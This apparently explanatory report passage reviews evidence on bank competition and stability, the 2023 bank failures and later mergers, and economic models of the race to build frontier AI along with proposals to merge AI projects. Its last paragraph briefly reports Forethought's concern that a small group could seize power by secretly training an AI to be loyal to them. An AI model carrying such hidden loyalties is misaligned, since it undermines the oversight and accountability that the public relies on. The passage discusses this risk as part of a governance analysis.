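where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. By convention, a t of about 2 makes a result statistically significant. With 96 degrees of freedom, a t of 2 gives a partial correlation of 0.20. With 996, it gives only 0.06. A large study can therefore find a significant effect that is too small to matter much. One common guide, based on more than 22,000 estimates from across economics, treats 0.07 as small, 0.17 as medium and 0.33 as large.

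Zigraiova and Havranek coded results as positive when competition was associated with stability. The average was −0.001, or −0.012 when every study had equal weight regardless of how many estimates it contained.

An average can mislead if researchers or journals tend to leave out results they dislike, which is called publication bias. The usual test compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Imprecise studies produce scattered results, and if nobody suppresses any, they should miss in both directions about equally. If results on one side go missing, the average will drift to the other side as precision falls. Researchers estimate the drift with the equation

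partial correlation = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Here b₀ is the effect a perfectly precise study would find, and b₁ measures the bias. If b₀ is 0.03 and b₁ is −1, studies with a standard error of 0.02 will report an effect of 0.01 on average, and those with a standard error of 0.10 will report −0.07.

Zigraiova and Havranek found negative values of b₁, which suggests that results favourable to competition were less likely to be reported. After correcting for this, they estimated the average at between 0.005 and 0.065, still below the guide's threshold for a small effect.

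Bandaranayake and colleagues, who had also repeated Schaeck's work on competition and crises, then replicated Zigraiova and Havranek's meta-analysis. They recoded the original studies by hand and added 762 estimates from 35 other studies, for a total of 1,360. The simple average was again −0.001. The corrected averages ranged from −0.018 to 0.054, and none was statistically significant. The new studies alone also showed a negligible effect, so the average does not depend on which papers the original meta-analysis included.

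The evidence for publication bias was weaker. Most of the eight estimates of b₁ were again negative and fairly large, but only one was statistically significant. When the researchers gave more weight to precise estimates, as is usual in meta-analysis, the sign of b₁ changed.

The replication also cast doubt on most of the original explanations for why studies disagree. Zigraiova and Havranek had listed 13 findings about how a study's data and methods affected its result, and the larger sample clearly supported only two: that studies using the H-statistic tend to report results more favourable to competition, and that using bank-level or country-level data makes no difference. The two teams' coding of the original studies matched almost 95 percent of the time, so even small differences in judgement can change this part of a meta-analysis.

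### What an average near zero can hide

Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove errors that many studies share. If booms bring both new banks and reckless lending, a regression that ignores the boom will overstate the danger of competition, and so will the average of 500 such regressions. Random error in the measures of competition also biases estimates, tending to pull them towards zero. A meta-analysis can't correct for either bias unless some of its studies have already done so. Most of the pooled estimates also concern the safety of individual banks, so the average gives little information about rare systemic crises.

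Even if every estimate were sound, competition could matter a great deal in each country and have no effect on average. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens set this out in a 2011 draft of their study of differences between countries. They wrote the estimated effect of a bank's market power on its safety as

β = p × F + (1 − p) × S

F is the safety a bank gains from market power because it has more to lose, and S, a negative number, is the safety it loses because higher loan rates push its borrowers into riskier projects. The weight p reflects how far conditions in a country favour the first effect. Suppose F is 10 and S is −6. Market power then raises safety by 2 in a country where p is 0.5 and lowers it by 2 in a country where p is 0.25, so a researcher who pooled the two countries would find no effect.

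A curved relationship can disappear in the same way. If 4 percent of banks fail where competition is weak, 2 percent where it is moderate and 4 percent where it is strong, a straight line fitted to the three points is flat.

In 2013, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina looked for such a curve in Spain, where all the banks operated under the same national rules. They measured risk by the share of bad loans. With standard measures of concentration, they found the curved relationship that Martinez-Miera and Repullo had predicted. When they used the Lerner index instead, they found that banks with more market power over borrowers had fewer bad loans, which fits the franchise value argument, but they found no such link for market power over depositors. Carlson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that competition increases risk, which describes the Lerner index result better than the curved one.

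Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens studied banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009 and found that, on average, those with more market power were safer. In a draft of their paper, a fall of one standard deviation in the Lerner index was associated with a Z-score about 20 percent lower. Z-scores vary so much between banks that this is only about a sixth of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, so the result is closer to the near-zero average of the meta-analyses than the percentage suggests.

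Profits were also steadier in years when market power was higher, so the fact that the Lerner index and the Z-score both include profit probably does not explain the whole result.

The size of the effect varied widely between countries. In the published version by Beck and colleagues, competition did more harm in countries with generous deposit insurance, which lowers the cost of risk-taking for a bank with shrinking profits. It also did more harm in countries with tight limits on banks' activities, which leave them few other ways to earn money and may push them all into the same business.

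Competition also did more harm where lenders shared information about borrowers. A borrower who defaults in such a country will struggle to get another loan, so borrowers have reason to be careful even when interest rates are high. The lower loan rates that competition brings then do little to make borrowers safer, while thinner margins still weaken the bank. Well-developed stock exchanges may have a similar effect, because a listed firm has to disclose more and has a reputation to protect.

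The published version adds that competition did more harm where systemic fragility was low. This fits Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, in which a bank's margin protects it best when its loans do not all default together. The draft instead emphasized that the effect was larger where banks resembled one another. Because the list changed between versions, the individual items are less certain than the finding that countries differ.

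In the draft, the researchers also estimated that in a country that responded to the 2008 crisis with more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on banks' activities, the same loss of market power was associated with a Z-score 38 percent lower, almost twice the average effect. Protecting depositors and restricting banks' activities could therefore make competition more dangerous, even if each measure has other benefits. The researchers did not claim to have proved cause and effect. They compared banks within the same country and year, so their results show how a bank fares when it has less market power than its rivals, but not what happens when a whole country's banking becomes more or less concentrated.

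## The bank failures of 2023 and the mergers since

Four large banks collapsed within eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Three were American regional banks (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic), and the fourth was Credit Suisse, a global bank based in Zurich. Other banks took over much of their business, which left banking more concentrated in both the United States and Switzerland.

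### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. As those customers raised money, the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value, and customers who could no longer raise money easily began to spend their deposits. About 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*).

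On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The next day depositors asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Hewlett (2023), the head of California's banking regulator, told the Senate that the bank ended that day with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but California closed the bank first. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

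Regulators closed Signature on 12 March. In a joint statement that evening, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those with balances above the $250,000 insurance limit. Shareholders and some bondholders lost their money, and the FDIC charged other banks a levy to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The Fed also offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed securities, which it counted at face value even if their market price had fallen.

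Neither bank was among the eight American banks that regulators classed as globally systemically important. The government protected their uninsured depositors anyway, because it feared runs on similar banks. A list of the largest banks is therefore an incomplete guide to where a government will step in. But that protection did not legally cover other banks, and many uninsured depositors moved their money from regional banks to the largest ones.

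### What the supervisors knew

Within two months, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. The review mainly blamed the bank's directors and managers, who had removed protection against rising rates and changed the assumptions in their risk models when the results looked bad. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

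Supervisors had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors gave its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, the top rating in 2021 and still rated it satisfactory in August 2022. Officials then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

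Supervisors delayed partly because a rating from the bank's days as a smaller firm had left the impression that it was well run, and the new team hesitated to overturn it. They also kept gathering evidence while they tried to reach a consensus. Staff numbers do not explain the delay, since the team grew from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, far more than Ireland had assigned to its largest banks before 2008.

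The review also blamed looser rules. After Congress eased the law in 2018, the Federal Reserve lowered capital and liquidity requirements for banks of this size and put more pressure on examiners to justify their demands. It accepted that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, but thought they would have made the bank more resilient.

A second review disputes that the 2018 law caused supervisors' delay in acting. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling and announced the first findings in September 2026. It concluded that staff knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. It also found that 96 percent of the social media activity about the run came after failure was inevitable, whereas the 2023 review had described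 the run as fuelled by social media.

Both reviews involved conflicts of interest. In the first, the Federal Reserve was judging itself. In the second, Bowman had voted for the looser rules as a governor, and a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed them. The Federal Reserve released the second review's findings without the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes this first instalment as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. The instalment therefore gives little reason to drop the original conclusion about the rules. The two reviews agree that supervisors had enough information to act sooner.

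### How a run can destroy franchise value

Marcus and Keeley both argue that a valuable franchise makes a bank careful because its owners would lose it if the bank failed. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deposit Franchise Runs* that a bank can lose its franchise first, when depositors leave, and fail as a result.

The franchise in question comes from cheap deposits. When market interest rates rise, banks pass on only part of the increase to depositors. Economists call that part the deposit beta, β. If market rates rise by 5 percentage points and β is 0.4, the bank pays depositors 2 points more and keeps the other 3. The value of the franchise per dollar of deposits is

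[(1 − β)r − c]/(r + δ)

where r is the long-term interest rate, c is the yearly cost of serving a dollar of deposits and δ is the share of deposits that customers withdraw each year in normal times. With β at 0.4, c at 1.2 percent and δ at 10 percent, the franchise of all American banks was worth about minus $0.45 trillion in 2021, when r was 1.5 percent. At the end of 2022, when r was 4 percent, it was worth $1.5 trillion. That gain roughly matched the banks' losses on their loans and securities, which helps explain why their share prices held up until March 2023.

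Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits, all uninsured, with a β of 0.2 and the same c and δ. Its loans and securities are worth $110 when rates are 1.5 percent and $98 when they are 4 percent:

| | Rates at 1.5% | Rates at 4%, depositors stay | Rates at 4%, depositors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities | 110 | 98 | 98 |
| Deposits owed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deposit franchise | 0 | 14 | 0 |
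| Value of the bank | 10 | 12 | −2 |

At the higher rate, the bank is solvent only if its depositors stay, so each depositor has reason to run if the others do, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model. In that model, the bank fails because it must end its projects early at a loss. Here, the bank can fail even if it sells every asset at the full market price, so requiring banks to hold easily sold assets does not prevent the run.

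Deposit insurance helps by preserving part of the franchise. If $70 of the deposits were insured, with the same beta and costs, those customers would stay, and their share of the franchise would be worth $10. The bank would be worth $8 even if every uninsured depositor left, so nobody would have a reason to run.

The bank could instead hold short-term assets, which would keep their value of $110 when rates rose. But if rates fell to zero, the cost of serving depositors would exceed the savings from paying them little. The franchise would be worth minus $12 and the bank minus $2. To be safe in both directions, it needs long-term assets and more capital. For protection at any interest rate, Drechsler and colleagues calculate the necessary capital per dollar of deposits as

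u(1 − β)

where u is the uninsured share and β is the beta on those deposits. If half the deposits are uninsured and their beta is 0.4, the bank needs 30 cents per dollar. That is far more than banks hold, though protection against a realistic range of rates would take less.

Applied to American banks just before the crisis, the method identifies the three that failed. The average bank's assets had lost about 8 percent of their value, against equity of about 10 percent. Most large banks would still have been worth at least 5 percent of their assets after losing every uninsured depositor. First Republic and Signature would have been worth about 2 percent, and Silicon Valley Bank would have had a negative value.

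By this estimate, fewer than 1 percent of banks were exposed to such a run. Erica Jiang and three co-authors had put the share at about a third if the government did not step in. The estimates differ mainly over the value banks get from insured deposits, which the lower estimate includes. That value depends on how long customers stay. Drechsler and colleagues assume ten years on average, while a federal regulator's figures for large banks suggest five or six, which would reduce that value. The small number of failures doesn't show which estimate is closer to right, because the government protected depositors before anyone could see how many other banks would have suffered runs.

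The model complicates the case for protecting banks from competition. Hellmann and colleagues wanted to limit competition for deposits because low-interest deposits give a bank more future profit to lose. If those deposits are uninsured, they also give it more to lose in a run. A bank that pays its uninsured depositors close to the market rate loses little future profit when they leave. Citigroup had many uninsured deposits in 2023 but paid close to market rates on them, and Drechsler and colleagues judge that it was not exposed to this risk. Whether market power over depositors makes a bank safer thus depends partly on whether those depositors are insured.

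### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of the 30 or so banks subject to the G20's stricter rules. At the end of 2022 it reported more liquid assets than required and common equity of 14.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, well above its required minimum. But customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, attributes the loss of confidence to repeated scandals, management errors and a strategy that the bank never carried out properly.

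The American failures unsettled Credit Suisse's customers again in March 2023. On 15 March the bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and withdrawals accelerated. The Swiss National Bank lent Credit Suisse tens of billions of francs, and on 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy it for about 3 billion francs in shares. The state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. UBS gave up that guarantee in August without using it.

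Like the American supervisors, FINMA had found many problems at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that needed action. It later said it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and asked for the authority to fine banks and hold individual managers responsible.

The parliamentary inquiry's December 2024 report was more critical. According to Wenger (2025), it concluded that Credit Suisse was mismanaged and that the authorities should have seen the danger sooner. The inquiry also criticised a 2017 concession in which FINMA, the bank's supervisor, relaxed the capital rules for the parent company's stakes in its subsidiaries. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements partly because of this concession.

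The authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and relied on a bail-in. In its October 2023 review of the year's failures, the Financial Stability Board called the international framework sound and the plan feasible, though it identified obstacles such as the treatment of bail-in under foreign securities laws. The Swiss government chose the sale because it feared that a bail-in would spread panic through already nervous markets. The parliamentary inquiry accepted that the sale had helped prevent a global financial crisis. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government, also credited the sale with ending the danger quickly, but thought it cast doubt on the too-big-to-fail rules.

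That doubt seems justified. Credit Suisse was the first global systemically important bank to come close to resolution, and the government preferred a merger. A bail-in also might not have solved the main problem, because it restores a bank's capital, and Credit Suisse's immediate trouble was that customers no longer trusted it. Much of its income came from managing wealthy clients' money, and it lost that income when they left.

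Some investors did bear losses. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, although shareholders received something. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and both FINMA and UBS appealed. If investors can't predict who will lose in a rescue, supervisors can learn less about a bank's risk from the price of such bonds.

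### One large bank and its capital

At the end of 2023 UBS had assets of about $1.7 trillion, close to twice Switzerland's yearly output. Iceland's three banks had far larger assets relative to the country's output in 2008, but UBS is a single firm. FINMA approved its merger with Credit Suisse without conditions in 2024, although the country's competition authority had found possible problems in some markets. Switzerland now has no second bank large enough to rescue UBS as UBS rescued Credit Suisse.

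The main reform under debate concerns how UBS funds its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank funds a subsidiary worth 100 with 60 of its own capital and 40 of debt. If it has to sell the subsidiary for 30 in a crisis, it loses 70, and 10 of that comes out of the capital that backed its home business. If it had used 90 of capital, the loss would not have affected the home business.

The Swiss government proposed requiring 100 percent. On 1 September 2026 a parliamentary committee backed a softer version that would let UBS meet part of the requirement with convertible bonds, according to Swissinfo's *UBS scores interim win on capital buffer rules* (2026). The Council of States, the upper house, overruled the committee on 23 September. It voted 29 to 16 for a requirement of 90 percent, all in common equity, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*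 (2026). On 24 November the economic committee of the National Council, the lower house, also supported 90 percent, by a narrow majority according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026). That left the decision to the full National Council.

UBS estimates that the 90 percent rule would raise the capital requirement for its main operating company by about $16 billion (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). Within hours of the committee's decision, the banking lobby warned of harm well beyond UBS and the financial sector (*Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council*, 2026). UBS's options range from retaining billions of dollars of extra capital to shrinking its foreign operations (Foy, *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, 2026). Shrinking would reduce both UBS's business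 and the losses that could fall on the Swiss state.

### How crises raise concentration

The American failures also ended in takeovers. First Citizens, about half the size of Silicon Valley Bank, bought most of that bank's business and roughly doubled in size. New York Community Bancorp took over much of Signature, which pushed its assets past $100 billion and made it subject to stricter rules. Less than a year later, it cut its dividend, partly to meet those rules. It also reported losses on property loans and needed more than $1 billion from private investors.

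JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, bought First Republic in May 2023. American law normally bars a bank from acquiring another if it would then hold more than 10 percent of the nation's deposits, and JPMorgan was already above that limit. The law makes an exception for failing banks, so this limit on concentration does not apply to rescues in a crisis, when the largest banks are the most likely buyers.

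These takeovers complicate simple comparisons of concentration and crises. Suppose a country has five equal banks, one fails, and another buys it. The share held by the three largest banks rises from 60 to 80 percent. A researcher who measures concentration after the crisis will record a crisis in a concentrated banking system, although concentration had nothing to do with the failure.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the same country tightens its rules and has no crisis for the next 20 years. In a study that covers both periods, the years of high concentration will be the calm ones, and concentration will seem to have brought stability. The same merger can therefore support either side of the debate, depending on the dates a researcher chooses. Measuring concentration before a crisis, as Beck and colleagues did in one of their tests, avoids the first error but not the second,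 because the starting level may result from an earlier crisis.

### Merger policy in 2025 and 2026

American regulators had become warier of mergers before they changed course. In a 2022 speech Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warned that if a large regional bank failed, the only realistic buyers might be the largest banks. Merging regional banks could therefore lead to still more concentration later. In September 2024 the OCC ended a procedure that automatically approved some merger applications 15 days after public comments closed. On the same day the FDIC said it would scrutinize more closely any merger that would create a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

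Both agencies reversed these policies in May 2025 under new leadership. The OCC restored the faster procedure, and the FDIC withdrew its 2024 policy because it had made the process less predictable. A 2010 law still requires regulators to consider whether a merger would put the financial system at risk.

Several large bank deals followed the failures of 2023. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve and the OCC approved Capital One's purchase of Discover, a deal worth $35 billion when announced. In October 2025 Fifth Third agreed to buy Comerica for $10.9 billion, and Huntington agreed to buy Cadence for $7.4 billion. In February 2026 Spain's Santander agreed to buy Connecticut-based Webster for about $12 billion.

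Supporters of such mergers argue that larger regional banks can spread the cost of technology and regulation over more customers and draw deposits from a wider range of customers. The failures of 2023 are some evidence for the second point, since Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were in the same industry and withdrew their money at the same time. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren argue that the deals create more banks that the government would feel forced to rescue.

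Drechsler and colleagues' model suggests that whether a merger prevents a run depends on the partner. In the example, the bank with no insured deposits would be worth minus $2 after a run, and the one with $70 of insured deposits would be worth $8. Merged, they would be worth $6, so uninsured depositors would have no reason to run. But if the first bank merged with one worth only $1 after a run, the merged bank would be worth minus $1, and a run could destroy both businesses. The events of 2023 give Hsu's warning mixed support, because the largest bank in the country bought First Republic but a smaller one bought Silicon Valley Bank.

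The European Central Bank, which supervises banks in the euro area, has been more welcoming of bank mergers than many national governments. It said in a 2021 guide that it would not normally demand extra capital from merging banks with a credible plan. Its officials have favoured cross-border mergers in particular, because a bank that lends in several countries can better survive a slump in one of them.

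National governments nevertheless obstructed several deals, including some within a single country. In June 2025 Spain ruled that if BBVA bought its smaller rival Sabadell, it would have to keep Sabadell as a separate company for at least three years. Sabadell's shareholders rejected the offer that October. Italy used its national security powers to set conditions on UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, and UniCredit withdrew in July 2025. The German government opposed UniCredit's attempt to gain control of Commerzbank.

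Spain cited aims such as protecting jobs and lending to small firms for its conditions, and financial stability was not the main ground for Italy's either. There is, however, a stability argument against cross-border mergers. Euro-area countries have kept separate deposit insurance schemes, so if a bank with branches in several countries failed, its home country's scheme would have to repay depositors in all of them. Iceland's deposit insurance fund had taken on obligations of this kind before 2008.

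## Race models and proposals to merge AI projects, 2016 to 2026

Keeley thought competition had made banks reckless, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar pressure. A company that spends an extra six months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If competition makes developers careless, having fewer of them might make AI safer, and some people have proposed merging the leading projects partly for that reason.

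The leading American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, compete with one another and with Chinese developers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead might last. Users' corrections and questions help a company improve its model, a good model helps programmers build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. Outsiders can't easily tell how close the race is, because companies often have stronger models in-house than those they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) accounts for this gap in its analysis.

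### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

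The outcome then depends only on how careful the winner was. With probability s, the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Here e measures the teams' enmity, from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so μ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

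- **Gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e on average, so the gain is εse/μ.
- **Loss.** With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is less likely to work. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the chance of disaster with five teams drops to 60 percent.

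Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams with more information. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams take risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest team.

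Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, the relative importance of capability, exceeds about 3.8, but the risk is already low in both cases at that point.

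The authors found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether knowing only their own capability is safer than knowing everyone's depends on enmity and μ, as the table shows.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and thought that joint projects could also reduce enmity. But their model is of little use for judging a merger that leaves only one project. Teams in the model cut corners only to beat a rival, so a single team would take every precaution by assumption. A real project without rivals might still hurry, to earn revenue or to please the government that pays for it. In Allen and Gale's model of banking, even a monopolist takes too much risk.

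### When safer technology leads to more risk

Precautions can also change how rivals behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that must decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before they have learned to control its risks. In the model, when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may achieve less than expected, or even backfire.

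Suppose a state can deploy a weak system with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the weak one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10 percent, and the state switches to it. The safety improvement has led to a rise in the chance of disaster from 2 to 10 percent. Economists call the state's response risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard because nobody else has agreed to bear part of the loss. If the researchers had cut the risk to 1 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer.

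In the same model, whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker one is. If they are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker side holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker side is not far behind, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. A merger that puts one project slightly ahead of a hostile rival could therefore increase the risk, while one that puts it far ahead could reduce it.

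### Economists' models from 2026

In 2026 several economists published models of the AI race that account for market structure in more detail. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises.

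The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms keep racing once their number passes a critical level, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. More money or computing power can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous in a crowded race. The researchers therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, although they also find that a cautious public project could make its private rivals more careful.

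Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, compare two rival developers with a monopolist. The monopolist keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profits from the next step exceeds the added chance of disaster. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3 percent, it continues when the chance of disaster is 2 percent and stops when it is 4 percent. Two rivals always go at least as far as the monopolist would. They stop at the same point if each sees immediately when the other stops and neither's progress changes the other's percentage gain from the next step.

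In this model, secrecy makes rivalry much more dangerous. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. A merger would remove this problem, but reliable inspections might too. The monopolist's behavior is not a good benchmark, because it considers only its own profits, not the harm to others.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists model two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since one could build a large lead before its rival noticed.

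In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The companies would remain separate under this policy. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for it. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

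Other models show that competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early or too late. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release a system now or test it first. The first to release gains market share, so both may release too early even though they would earn more together by waiting. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one proves safe, the other probably will too, and a head start is worth most against a rival that stays in the market. But if private testing reveals little, similarity can also lead each firm to wait for the other to try its system on the public first.

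Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a case in which competition helps safety. Several firms, such as travel agencies, build products on one developer's model. These firms lose customers when the model gives bad advice, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment. The result applies to everyday errors but not to catastrophes, because no company could bear the full losses from a global disaster.

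Direct evidence on behaviour is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. The maximum risk from unsafe choices was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and participants' own attitudes to risk all influenced their choices. But each race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether two competitors are safer than five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work over time.

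These economists draw on research about patent races, wars of attrition and information security. The literature reviews in Choi and colleagues' paper, Tsoy's paper and both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers include no studies of bank competition.

### Proposals for fewer projects

OpenAI made an early commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The commitment would combine projects only near the end of the race, and OpenAI would have to judge how close its rival was to AGI and whether it deserved help.

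OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact.

Other proposals would have governments build AGI together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded and fund jointly. But the name covers different ideas, and Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, uses it when discussing how scientists should respond to AI's growing role in research.

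*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best feasible joint project would look like. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. One option in the series is a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon or a scientific experiment, and its voting rules would have to satisfy both the United States and its partners.

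Some people want public ownership for other reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich men. Nationalisation would change who controls the companies, but it would end the race between them only if the government also combined their work.

Many governments have asked for less than a merger of AI projects. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither measure would change the number of developers.

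### The case against a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that combining Western countries' AGI work in a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but that the benefit would probably not be large. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and, if customers want safer products and can recognise them, build them.

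Merging American AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If pooling American computing power extended a six-month lead to twelve months, the merged project could spend much of a year on safety without falling behind. But if China merged its own projects in response and gained six months, the lead would be no longer than before. A large project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to let it pause.

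Another common argument for merging is that it would improve security, because spies would have fewer systems to attack and the government could help defend them. Forethought replies that a single project would be a more tempting target, and that the government could require strong security from several companies. It thinks a merger would probably stop weaker groups from stealing models, but might not stop China, which would have the means and a stronger motive.

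Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would have too much power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to those systems. Without rivals, a project could keep its most capable AI for itself and work more closely with the US government. Forethought fears that a small group could then seize power, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that, if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

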